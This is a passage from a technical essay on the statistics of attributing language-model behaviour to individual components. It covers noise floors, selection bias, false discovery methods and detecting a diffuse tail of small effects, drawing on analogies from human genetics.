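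Each draw takes a whole row because scores on the same prompt tend to move together. In the example, the tail's total has a standard error of 0.08 if the errors are independent across components. If the errors of every pair of components have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.79, which is larger than the total itself. Resampling each component separately would miss this increase. If several prompts share a template or a subject, the researcher should resample them together as a unit.

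If the researcher resamples before splitting, copies of the same prompt can end up in both halves and bring the selection bias back. Bootstrapping the signed curve without any split is worse, because each resample adds new noise to scores that are already noisy, and the researcher then sorts by these noisier scores. In the network without a tail, the resampled curves would peak at about 1.9, so the bootstrap band would lie above a curve that is already far too high.

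### How the total changes the percentage

The same ten components can account for very different shares of an effect, depending on the denominator. In the network with a real tail, they account for 20% of the summed absolute scores, 28% of the summed positive scores and 50% of the net sum. In the network without one, the shares are 20%, 34% and about 100%.

Some published shares count only contributions of one sign. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examines a language model's choice between a true fact and a counterfactual one, and reports that two heads account for almost 70% of the total negative contribution, which favours the true fact. Their share of the net effect could be much larger or smaller, depending on how strongly other heads favour the counterfactual.

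An absolute total can grow even without noise if the researcher divides the network more finely. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divided each neuron's contribution in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, first among the neuron's outgoing edges, then among the full paths from the neuron to the output. The net contribution stayed the same, but the ratio of the absolute total to the net was roughly three times as large for paths as for edges, because the finer division separated more positive and negative parts.

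A net sum has the opposite problem when it is close to zero. If positive scores add up to 5.0 and negative ones to −4.9, the net sum is 0.1, and a single component with a score of 0.5 accounts for 500% of it. A safer choice is the measured difference between the full model and the model with every component ablated, which is also the denominator of faithfulness. This difference doesn't accumulate the errors of a thousand scores, though the scores may not add up to it.

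Researchers who report that the top $k$ components explain X% therefore need to state $k$, the total number of components, the number of prompts and the noise floor. If the researcher in the example had scored 10,000 components instead of 1,000, and the extra 9,000 were pure noise, the top ten's share of the absolute total would have fallen from 20% to 2.4%.

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each attention head affects a model's choice of tool, such as a weather lookup or a translator. The top five heads account for 22% of the summed effect in Gemma 3 4B (16.1 of 73.3) but 6% in Qwen 3 4B (1.45 of 25.8). Qwen has 1,152 heads and Gemma has 272, which can make the choice look much more spread out in Qwen. In both models, the top five heads have 12 to 13 times the share they would have if all heads contributed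 equally. Wu and colleagues warn that models with more heads have larger sums, so they compare the strongest components.

These averages cover only ten pairs of tools and have no noise floor. If the totals add up the absolute values of the averages, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.85 between tool pairs could produce all of Gemma's total outside the top five heads. In Qwen, 0.08 would be enough. Both standard deviations are well below the effect of the strongest head, which is 6.48 in Gemma and 0.44 in Qwen, so noise could plausibly account for much of the total outside the top five in either model.

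### Published curves

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found circuits for subject-verb agreement on one set of sentence pairs and measured their faithfulness on another. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. About 100 features explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of the performance of Gemma-2-2B. With neurons, explaining half of the performance took around 1,500 for Pythia-70M and 50,000 for Gemma-2-2B.

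The winner's curse therefore can't account for the gap, but the counts are not quite comparable. The feature circuits also include error terms, each containing everything the autoencoder failed to capture at one place in the network. Leaving out the error terms for the model's running sum severely reduced the performance the circuits could reach.

Marks and colleagues also found that ablating only a few of the circuit's features eliminated the models' performance on the task. But keeping only a few was far from enough to produce that performance, and an 86-node circuit in Pythia had a faithfulness of only 0.21 on one version of the task. A removal curve can thus reach zero after a few components even if the behaviour needs many more.

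Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, also separated ranking heads from measuring their effect. He fixed a model's yes/no answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to another question about chess. He ranked attention heads by a gradient estimate on half of the subjects, then patched the top ten together on the other half. These ten heads carried 106–144% of the shift in the three smallest instruction-tuned models but only 28–40% in the two models with 70 billion parameters or more. Ten random heads carried between −1% and 10%. Shares above 100% are possible because the remaining heads shift the answer in the opposite direction.

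Only attention heads can carry information from the first answer to later words, so patching all of them there would reproduce the whole shift. The missing 60–72% in the largest models must therefore depend on heads outside the top ten. It could come from hundreds of small contributions, a few dozen medium ones, or some large ones that the gradient estimate ranked too low. Larger models also have more heads, so ten is a smaller fraction of them.

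In *Representations in Motion* (2026), Yang, Chan and colleagues looked for the heads that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give false answers when told to lie. They ranked heads by their individual effects, then patched the top 1 to 30 together. A handful of the top heads recovered most of the effect, while the same number of random heads did almost nothing. Their description doesn't mention using separate prompts for the ranking. Using the same prompts for ranking and patching would probably matter little for the first few heads, whose effects are large, but it could inflate the later part of the curve. The random heads don't control for this, because nobody selected them for scoring well on those prompts.

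Liu and colleagues plotted a signed curve for their digit network and likewise describe no separate images for the ranking. Fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the edges and close to 10% of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that the computation is much sparser across paths. The order is reversed in absolute numbers, since 10% of a layer of 128 neurons is about 13 neurons, while 0.1% of the network's 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million. The lack of separate images doesn't matter if the curve only describes the images they used, because the contributions on those images are exact apart from a small numerical error. A claim about new images would need the ranking to come from one set of images and the totals from another.

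## Reading the distribution of effect sizes

Researchers can plot the scores as a histogram and ask what distribution of true effects would have produced it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* includes one for the name task. Edges in the known circuit tend to lie further from zero than other edges, and only six edges outside the circuit have scores beyond ±0.25. The other edges outside the circuit may score near zero because their effects are small or because they have none. To tell which, researchers need to know how wide the histogram would be if it contained only noise.

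### Subtracting the noise

Each observed score is a true effect plus an error, so the histogram of scores is a blurred version of the histogram of true effects. If the errors average zero, then on average their squares simply add to those of the true effects. With $N$ components and a standard error of $\mathrm{se}_c$ for component $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \hat{\mu}_c^2\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \mu_c^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \mathrm{se}_c^2.$$

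Measurement noise makes the scores more spread out than the true effects. Subtracting the mean squared standard error from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of the variance of the true effects.

The calculation is easier with z-scores, which are scores divided by their standard errors. Noise alone gives a mean squared z-score of 1. In the 1,000-component example with 400 prompts, each of the 990 tail components has a true effect of 0.2 standard errors, so the tail's mean squared z-score is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. If the components' errors are independent, noise alone gives this mean a standard deviation of about √(2/990) = 0.045. The excess over 1 is therefore 0.9 standard deviations, which is no evidence of a real tail. With 4,000 prompts, the mean would be 1.4, an excess of about 9 standard deviations.

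A failure to find an excess can be weak evidence too. With 400 prompts, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a tail only if the typical effect is at least about 0.0008. If 990 effects of that size all had the same sign, they would add up to 0.83, more than the ten leading components contribute. Researchers who find no tail should therefore report how large a tail they could have missed. Bayat Makou and colleagues do this for their negative result, noting that their test could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

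The sum of the scores is more sensitive than the mean square here because all the tail effects are positive. With 400 prompts, the sum is already about six standard errors above zero. But unlike the mean square, it would miss a tail whose positive and negative effects cancel.

The mean square is reliable only if the standard errors are. If the errors of every pair of components have a correlation of 0.1, the excess with 4,000 prompts falls from 9 standard deviations to 2.7. A small sample also inflates the mean square, because the researcher has to estimate the standard errors from the same prompts. With 20 prompts and normally distributed scores, noise alone gives a mean squared z-score of 1.12.

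Templates can cause a much larger error. With the earlier spread of 0.02 between 15 templates, a researcher who treats the 400 prompts as independent will get a mean squared z-score of about 4.5, even if the tail components have no average effect over all possible templates. To support a claim about templates in general, the researcher should calculate each standard error from the 15 template averages.

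The mean square describes only the typical size of the true effects. Deconvolution is the attempt to recover their whole distribution, $g$, from the distribution of the scores, $f$. If every score has the same standard error and normal errors, the two are related by

$$f(x) = \int g(\mu)\,\frac{1}{\mathrm{se}}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\mathrm{se}}\right) d\mu,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve. Blurring almost erases any detail in $g$ that is much narrower than the standard error, so very different distributions of true effects can produce nearly the same histogram. Researchers need either more prompts or an assumption about the shape of $g$.

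### Power laws, lognormals and unequal noise

Researchers often assume that effect sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are much more common than under a normal curve. The tail consists of the extreme values, here the leading components and those just below them, not the many small scores. In a power law, the density of effects of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ above some minimum $x_{\min}$. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a normal curve. *Powerlaw* (2013), a paper about a software package for fitting such distributions, explains that lognormals arise when positive random quantities multiply. This could plausibly happen in a network, for example if a component's effect depends on its activity multiplied by how strongly later layers respond to it. Turner and colleagues' measurements in a one-layer transformer also involve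 a lognormal distribution.

A straight stretch on a histogram with two logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, although researchers often rely on it. A power law looks straight on these axes, but other distributions can too. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent. On 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, lines fitted to the histogram gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the bin width.

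Clauset and colleagues propose a procedure with three steps. The researcher first chooses the $x_{\min}$ at which the data and the fitted curve agree best, and estimates the exponent from the $m$ values above it:

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + m\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\min}}\right]^{-1}.$$

On the same 10,000 values, this gave 2.50. The researcher then generates artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a power law to each one, and counts how many match their own fit less closely than the real data match theirs. If 10% or fewer do, the researcher rejects the power law. Finally, a likelihood ratio test compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal.

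They applied this to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws, including city populations and earthquakes. They found 17 consistent with a power law but could rule out a lognormal for only one of the 24. They considered the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies, but *Powerlaw* later reported that a lognormal fits those equally well.

Contribution scores are harder to test than most of these data sets. Clauset and colleagues got good estimates of $x_{\min}$ with about 1,000 values above it, but GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads. The fit also excludes everything below $x_{\min}$, where most of the small scores are. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of edge weights in graphs used for shortest-path problems, the power law passed only where the fit covered about 0.009% of the edges. Even a good fit to the leading components would be little evidence about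 the rest, and extending it to smaller scores would only assume a particular shape for the tail.

Noise alone can also produce a heavy-tailed histogram if some components' scores vary more from prompt to prompt than others. Suppose 990 components have no true effect, but 900 have a standard error of 0.001 and 90 have one of 0.01. All the scores together have a standard deviation of about 0.0032. A normal curve would put about 3 of the 990 scores more than three standard deviations from zero, but here about 31 would be that far out, all from the noisier group. The largest would typically be about 0.027, over half the size of a leading component in the earlier example. With a suitable mix of standard errors, the extremes of pure noise follow a power law exactly.

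Dividing each score by its own standard error removes this effect. All 990 z-scores then follow the same normal curve, and only about 3 lie beyond three standard deviations. This correction probably matters in practice, because Méloux and colleagues often found standard deviations of about half the mean, so noise would differ between components with different means.

Z-scores are a poor guide to effect sizes. If every component's standard deviation were half its mean, every z-score with 400 prompts would be about 40, whether the effect was large or tiny. Researchers therefore need z-scores to check for noise, but they need the original scores and their standard errors to study effect sizes.

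### Estimating how many effects are real

Biologists faced a similar problem when they began to measure thousands of genes at once. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, treats each gene as either null, with a true effect of zero, or non-null. If a share $p_0$ of all genes is null, the density of z-scores is

$$f(z) = p_0 f_0(z) + (1-p_0) f_1(z),$$

where $f_0$ is the density for null genes and $f_1$ the density for the others. The probability that a gene with score $z$ is null, called the local false discovery rate, is $p_0 f_0(z)/f(z)$.

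We can estimate this rate by counting. Efron used data on 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3. He expected about 2.7 null genes in that range, so roughly one in six of the 17 was probably null. The method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the mix of null and non-null genes from the data and uses this mix to judge each gene.

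An older rule, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, lists probable discoveries. It uses a p-value for each component, which is the probability that noise alone would give a score at least as extreme. The researcher chooses a tolerable share of false discoveries $q$, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $qk/N$, and lists the first $k$ components. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share $q$ of the list is null.

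In the 1,000-component example with $q = 0.1$, all ten leading components are on the list. An eleventh is added only if the eleventh-smallest p-value is at most 0.0011. On average, about 1.1 of the other 990 components fall below this value if they are all noise, and about 1.4 do if the tail is real. The list is therefore nearly the same in both networks, and its length gives almost no information about the tail.

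Efron's data show the same gap between how many effects exist and how many a researcher can identify. He estimated that 93% of the genes were null and about 422 were not, but only 51 had a local false discovery rate of 0.2 or less. Most of the non-null genes had scores in a range where null genes outnumbered them. He expected a repeat of the study to produce another list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. A network may therefore have many real effects even if repeated experiments identify different components.

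Two parts of Efron's method would be a problem for a real tail. He assumes that at least 90% of cases are null, but in the example network none are. He also recommends that when the standard normal curve doesn't fit, researchers use an empirical null, a curve whose center and width are estimated from the middle of the histogram. In the example, the tail makes up the middle of the histogram, so the researcher would estimate a null curve centered on 0.2 instead of zero and conclude that all 990 components were null.

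In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the paper, Efron notes that false discovery rate estimates stay relatively unbiased on average when scores are correlated. An estimate from a single data set can still be far off.

*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) introduced adaptive shrinkage, which also estimates the distribution of true effects. It uses each component's score and standard error, so imprecise scores have less influence. It assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak, usually at zero. In its simplest form, it models that distribution as a share of exact zeros plus a mixture of normal curves of different widths. If a true effect comes from a curve with variance $\sigma_k^2$, its score has variance $\sigma_k^2 + \mathrm{se}_c^2$, so the fit subtracts the noise automatically. In *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*,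 the method's error rate rose only slightly when the effects had more than one peak.

The results include the estimated distribution, each component's local false discovery rate and a corrected estimate of its effect, which is pulled further towards zero when the score is noisier. Stephens also recommends the local false sign rate, the probability of getting an effect's sign wrong. This is often more useful than the probability that the effect is exactly zero, since an exact zero may be implausible. If the tail effects follow a normal curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0005, a component scoring two standard errors above zero still has a 35% chance of a negative true effect.

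Méloux and colleagues suggest replacing plain averages with such shrinkage estimates to make circuits more stable. But adding up shrunken scores could make a real tail disappear. With the same normal curve centered on zero, each tail score shrinks to about 4% of its value, and their expected total falls from 0.495 to 0.019. Stephens's software can also estimate where the peak lies, which would largely avoid this problem if the data were good enough to locate the peak at 0.0005.

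None of these methods can reliably distinguish a true zero from an effect much smaller than the standard error. For example, all 990 tail components in one network might have effects of size 0.0005, while in another network 99 have effects of size 0.00158 and the other 891 have none. If half the non-zero effects in each network are negative, the mean squared z-score with 400 prompts is 1.04 in both and the histograms are practically identical, even though the true-null share is 0% in the first tail and 90% in the second. The two would be easy to tell apart with 40,000 prompts, but even smaller effects would then raise the same problem.

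Stephens resolves the ambiguity by choosing the largest null share consistent with the data, because underestimating it would lead to too many false discoveries. In one of his simulations, every effect came from a normal curve and none was exactly zero, yet many z-scores were close to zero. A high estimated null share should therefore be read as an upper limit. It doesn't rule out a real tail, because the method could be counting every effect in that tail as zero.

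### Detecting effects without locating them

We can sometimes show that real effects exist without knowing which components have them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, build on a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

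Tukey suggested comparing the two numbers formally. Donoho and Jin extend his idea by trying every significance level $t$ up to some limit $\alpha_0$ and taking the largest excess:

$$\mathrm{HC}^* = \max_{0 < t \le \alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\left[(\text{fraction significant at } t) - t\right]}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}.$$

In the example with a real tail and 400 prompts, about 73 of the 990 tail components would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for positive effects. Noise alone would produce about 50. The excess is 3.5 standard deviations, so some of the effects are almost certainly real if the errors are independent. But we can't tell which of the 73 would have been significant from noise alone.

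Higher criticism is most useful when real effects are rare. Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests, of which 1,000 had a true effect of about two standard errors. About 44 scores should then exceed 4.07 standard errors, compared with 23 from noise alone. That is an excess of 4.3 standard deviations, even though about half of the 44 are noise and nearly all of the 1,000 real effects score below 4.07. Weak, rare effects are easiest to detect among scores about twice their true size, because noise scores become rare faster than real ones as the threshold rises.

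They also worked out when detection is possible in very large samples. If a share $N^{-\beta}$ of the components has a true effect of $\sqrt{2r \ln N}$ standard errors, higher criticism detects them when $r$ is greater than

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4},\\[2pt] (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1, \end{cases}$$

and no test can detect them when $r$ is smaller. With 10,000 components of which 40 have real effects, $\beta$ is 0.6 and the limit is about 1.4 standard errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule needs about 1.6 in the same case, so an empty list of discoveries doesn't establish that there is nothing to find. Identifying the individual components takes considerably larger effects.

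These limits can be optimistic for realistic sample sizes. Donoho and Jin calculated that for some effects above the limit, even ten billion tests would not give a clear result. They also recommend ignoring p-values below $1/N$, because the smallest p-value often produces a large statistic by chance.

The formula assumes that all real effects have the same size. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes later work in which the sizes vary, and how much they vary strongly affects whether the effects can be detected.

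### Measuring concentration with one number

Researchers may also want a single number for how concentrated the effects are. The participation ratio is the effective number of components that share the total:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_c |\mu_c|\right)^2}{\sum_c \mu_c^2}.$$

If $k$ components have equal effects and the rest have none, the participation ratio is $k$. Four effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a sum of 1 and a sum of squares of 0.30, so their participation ratio is $1^2/0.30 \approx 3.3$.

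Noise inflates the ratio, as it inflates any sum of absolute scores. In the 1,000-component example, the true ratio is 39 for the network with a real tail and 10 for the network without one, but the ratio measured with 400 prompts is about 200 for both.

| Participation ratio | Real tail | No real tail |
|---|---|---|
| True effects | 39 | 10 |
| Scores from 400 prompts | 201 | 196 |
| Scores from 40,000 prompts | 39 | 19 |

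If all the effects have the same sign, the researcher can correct most of this by using the signed sum in the numerator and subtracting the squared standard errors from the denominator. If the signs are mixed, the signed sum is too small, and the researcher needs more prompts or an estimate of the distribution of true effects.

Other concentration measures have the same weakness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses one called normalized momentum, which is the average rank of the components, with each weighted by its share of the total absolute effect. For the true effects in the example, it is 254 for the network with a real tail and 5.5 for the network without one. But with scores from 400 prompts, it rises to about 240 for the network without a tail.

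## Testing whether the tail as a whole carries behaviour

A tail can have a clearly measurable total effect even if no single component does. In the 1,000-component example with 400 prompts, each of the 990 tail components has a true effect of 0.2 standard errors. Adding up $N$ such scores multiplies the true effect by $N$, but independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The tail's total true effect is therefore 0.2 × √990 ≈ 6.3 standard errors.

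Researchers usually score every component on the same prompts, though, so the errors may not be independent. A sample that happens to include many prompts with a strong response could raise hundreds of scores together. If each component has a true effect $\mu$ and a standard error $\mathrm{se}$, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the total lies

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu/\mathrm{se}}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}}$$

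standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.1 reduces this from 6.3 to 0.6. Having more components would hardly help, because $z$ can never exceed $(\mu/\mathrm{se})/\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.63 here.

### Adding up the scores prompt by prompt

The researcher can avoid guessing the correlation by adding up the tail on each prompt first and averaging over prompts afterwards:

$$T_i = \sum_{c \in \text{tail}} s_{c,i}, \qquad \bar{T} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i, \qquad \mathrm{se}(\bar{T}) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(T_i)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

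Each prompt then gives a single number, and the spread of these numbers already reflects any correlation between components. In the example, $T_i$ has a standard deviation of 1.6 if the errors are independent and 15.7 if they have a correlation of 0.1. In the correlated case, the researcher would need about 4,000 prompts for the tail's total to be two standard errors above zero.

Correlation can also make the total more precise. If effects add up, the scores of all components on a prompt sum to the change in that prompt's logit difference. It would be odd for the tail to vary by 15.7 between prompts when the average total is about 1, so the errors in a real network probably partly offset each other. If $T_i$ varied by only 0.5, the standard error would be 0.025, about a third of what independent errors would give.

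As with single scores, a claim about templates in general needs an error calculated from the template averages. The leading components should also be chosen using a separate set of prompts, because the winner's curse would otherwise make the tail's total too low.

### Subtracting the leading components from the total

A cheaper test scores only the leading components. The researcher measures how much the logit difference falls when every component is ablated at once, then subtracts the leading components' scores:

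$$R_i = \left[M(x_i) - M_\varnothing(x_i)\right] - \sum_{c \in \text{leading}} s_{c,i}.$$

Here $M_\varnothing$ is the logit difference with everything ablated. In the example with a real tail, the average remainder is 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495. Measuring the remainder takes 12 runs per prompt instead of about 1,000, and its standard error again comes from the spread across prompts.

The test assumes that effects add up. Suppose two heads can each supply the same contribution of 0.3, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. Both heads score zero, and the remainder contains 0.3 that looks like a tail but comes from two components. If two components are instead both necessary for a contribution of 0.3, each scores 0.3, so the sum counts the contribution twice and the remainder is 0.3 too low, which could hide a real tail. A non-zero remainder could therefore come from interactions between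 components as well as from many small contributions.

### When positive and negative effects cancel

Suppose half of the tail components have a true effect of 0.001 and the other half −0.001. The total is zero, so no test of the sum can detect these effects, but a test of their spread, such as the mean squared z-score, can. With 400 prompts and independent errors, the mean squared z-score is 1.16, which is 3.6 standard deviations above what noise alone would give. Removing only the positive half would lower the logit difference by about 0.5, so these effects could matter in practice.

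Researchers can avoid relying on accurate standard errors by splitting the prompts into independent halves $A$ and $B$ and multiplying each component's two averages:

$$Q = \sum_{c \in \text{tail}} \hat{\mu}_c^{A}\,\hat{\mu}_c^{B}.$$

The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so each product averages $\mu_c^2$, whether the effect is positive or negative. In the example, $Q$ is 2.5 standard deviations above zero, compared with 3.6 for the mean square. Splitting loses some sensitivity, but a wrong estimate of the noise no longer shifts the expected result.

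### How geneticists found a real tail

Human geneticists faced the same question about DNA. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of common genetic variants, one at a time, to see whether each is associated with a trait. Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2021), in *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics*, explain that the usual threshold is a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, because testing the whole genome amounts to about a million independent tests. By 2010, about 50 variants had passed this threshold for height. Together they explained about 5% of the variation between people. Geneticists estimated that about 80% of the variation was heritable, and they called the gap missing heritability.

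The International Schizophrenia Consortium (2009), in *Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia that overlaps with bipolar disorder*, tested whether variants too weak to pass the threshold mattered together. It started with 74,062 roughly independent variants and estimated their effects in 2,176 men with schizophrenia and 1,642 without. It then gave each woman in a separate sample a score,

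$$S_k = \sum_j w_j\, g_{jk},$$

where $g_{jk}$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that woman $k$ carries and $w_j$ is the variant's estimated effect in men (the logarithm of its odds ratio).

The consortium got its clearest results with a very loose threshold, p < 0.5. The score then used 37,655 variants, only slightly more than the 37,031 expected by chance. Yet it was higher in the 1,146 women with schizophrenia than in the 1,945 without (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁹) and explained about 3% of the variance. Noise in the men's data could not have produced this difference, because it would have been unrelated to which women had the disease.

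The share also grew as the consortium added weaker variants. Simulations showed that this wouldn't happen if only 100 variants with larger effects were responsible. Most of those would already have been included at p < 0.01, and adding more variants would have diluted the score with noise. The simulations that matched the data all implied that the measured variants could explain about 34% of the variance if their effects were known precisely. But the number of variants with effects was much less certain. The proportion that had an effect or were linked to a variant that did was only 6% in some matching simulations and 100% in another.

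Ancestry could also have explained the result, because it can be related to both people's DNA and their risk of disease. The consortium therefore estimated effects in samples from the British Isles and tested them in samples from Sweden, Portugal and Bulgaria, then did the reverse, with similar results. Scores based on the full sample explained 3.2% of the variance in an independent European-American sample, but only 0.4% in an African-American one, where the variants have different frequencies and correlations. The scores also predicted bipolar disorder, but none of six non-psychiatric diseases, including Crohn's disease and type 2 diabetes.

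Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, didn't score individual variants at all. They used 294,831 variants from 3,925 people who were not closely related. If many variants have small effects, two people who happen to share slightly more of them should be slightly more similar in height. The researchers treated the effects as random draws with a mean of zero, so that the heights $y_j$ and $y_k$ of two people have the covariance

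$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_j, y_k) = A_{jk}\,\sigma_g^2,$$

where $A_{jk}$ measures their genetic similarity and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance that all the variants explain together.

They estimated that the variants explained 45% of the variation in height, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. This is nine times the share explained by the variants that had passed individual tests. The method tests the spread of the effects, so effects of opposite sign don't cancel. A simpler check compared the squared height difference between each pair of people with their genetic similarity. It gave about 51% and showed that a few unusual people were not responsible for the result.

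Yang (2011) repeated the estimate with 11,586 people and again got about 45%. The variance each chromosome explained was proportional to its length, as expected if small effects were spread throughout the genome.

Differences in ancestry can also raise many test statistics at once. Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues (2015), in *LD Score Regression Distinguishes Confounding from Polygenicity in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, separate this from real effects by using the fact that people tend to inherit neighboring variants together. A variant that is correlated with many others picks up more of their real effects, but the bias from ancestry is largely unrelated to this. They therefore calculate an LD score $\ell_j$ for each variant, which is the sum of its squared correlations with nearby variants, and fit

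$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_j^2] = \frac{n h^2}{K}\,\ell_j + n a + 1.$$

Here $\chi_j^2$ is the variant's squared z-score, $n$ the number of people, $K$ the number of variants, $h^2$ the variance they explain together, and $a$ the size of the bias. Real effects appear in the slope, and bias raises the intercept above 1.

In two simulations, the test statistics were equally inflated, but the intercept was 1.30 when ancestry caused the inflation and 1.006 when real effects did. In schizophrenia data from about 70,000 people, the mean squared z-score was 1.613 and the intercept was 1.07. If the model was right, bias accounted for at most about 11% of the amount by which the mean exceeded 1. The method can fail if effect sizes are related to the LD score, for example if all the variants with real effects are rare.

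### Applying the genetic tests to a network

Most of these steps have a counterpart in a network.

| Genetics | Network |
|---|---|
| Estimate effects in men, test the score in women | Estimate scores on half of the prompts, test them on the other half |
| Repeat in other populations | Repeat with other templates and other kinds of counterfactual |
| Test the score on six unrelated diseases | Test the same components on an unrelated behaviour |
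| Compare people who share more or fewer variants | Ablate random subsets and compare runs that share more or fewer components |
| Divide the variance among chromosomes | Divide the effect among layers |
| Compare test statistics with LD scores | No clear counterpart |

The split-data product $Q$ uses the same logic as the schizophrenia score. A weight from one sample is useful in another only if it reflects a real effect, and a negative weight is as informative as a positive one. An LD score for networks would have to be a property that increases a component's measured real effect but not the artefacts of the intervention. The size of the change a patch makes wouldn't work, for example, because a larger change can increase both.

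Directly copying the test based on shared variants could mislead researchers. Suppose a researcher ablates each component in the 1,000-component example with probability one half and measures how the logit difference varies between runs. A component's share of this variance depends on its squared effect. The squared effects sum to 0.025 for the ten leading components and about 0.00025 for the 990 in the tail. The tail would therefore explain only about 1% of the variance, even though it contributes half of the behaviour. A share of variance suits geneticists because they want to explain differences between people, but researchers who want to know how much of a behaviour the tail produces need the sum of its effects.

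Networks also have an advantage over genomes, because researchers can set a component's value directly. When they keep the prompt fixed and change only the patched component, there is no equivalent of the ancestry differences that can confound genetic studies. They can also remove the whole tail and measure the result, which geneticists can't do with thousands of variants in a person.

But components often interact strongly, as backup heads do. Yang and colleagues fitted a model in which effects add up, which was enough for their purpose because the missing heritability was defined as the additive part. Brandes and colleagues still list among the field's open problems effects that depend on combinations of genes. In a network, a good additive estimate could miss much of what happens when many components change together.

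Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model in 2017 to explain why so many genetic variants affect a trait. In this model, a limited number of core genes affect the trait directly, and almost every other gene active in the relevant cells can affect it slightly by influencing the core genes. Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*. They cite an estimate that 71–100% of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to schizophrenia, and they consider it biologically unlikely that nearly all variants act directly.

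A positive total effect from the tail could come from hundreds of components contributing directly to the output, or from those components slightly changing the input to a few leading heads. Researchers could distinguish these by holding the leading heads' outputs fixed while patching the tail. If the tail's effect disappeared, it must have passed through those heads.

### Null controls

Researchers can create a null control, in which every true average effect is zero, by randomly swapping the labels of the original and counterfactual prompts within each pair. If effects are roughly linear, swapping the labels reverses the sign of every score on that pair. The researcher can therefore take a table with one row of scores per prompt, give each whole row a random sign, and recalculate the tail's total. This needs no new runs and preserves the correlations between components. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled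 data sets give a total at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048.

If the researcher used the scores to select components, each shuffle should repeat that selection. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which studies small sets of attention heads, uses a control of this kind by exchanging labels within pairs and rerunning its whole selection procedure. In the 1,000-component example, a signed cumulative curve from shuffled data with 400 prompts would climb to about 1.0 even though no component had a true average effect. A researcher who kept the components in their original order after each shuffle would miss this bias.

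Another control is to apply the method to an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues argue for this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests.

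The paper reports a similar problem with BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. On a grammar task, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

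An untrained network is a less suitable control for testing a tail of contribution scores because it doesn't perform the task, and its scores may vary less between prompts, which would make the noise floor look too low. A closer control keeps the trained network and changes the output measure. For the name task, a researcher could measure each patch's effect on the logit difference between two names that appear in neither prompt, choosing their order at random. Every component then has a true average effect of zero, because swapping the names flips the score's sign. The noise may still be smaller than for the names in the prompts, so the researcher should compare the spreads of the two sets of scores.

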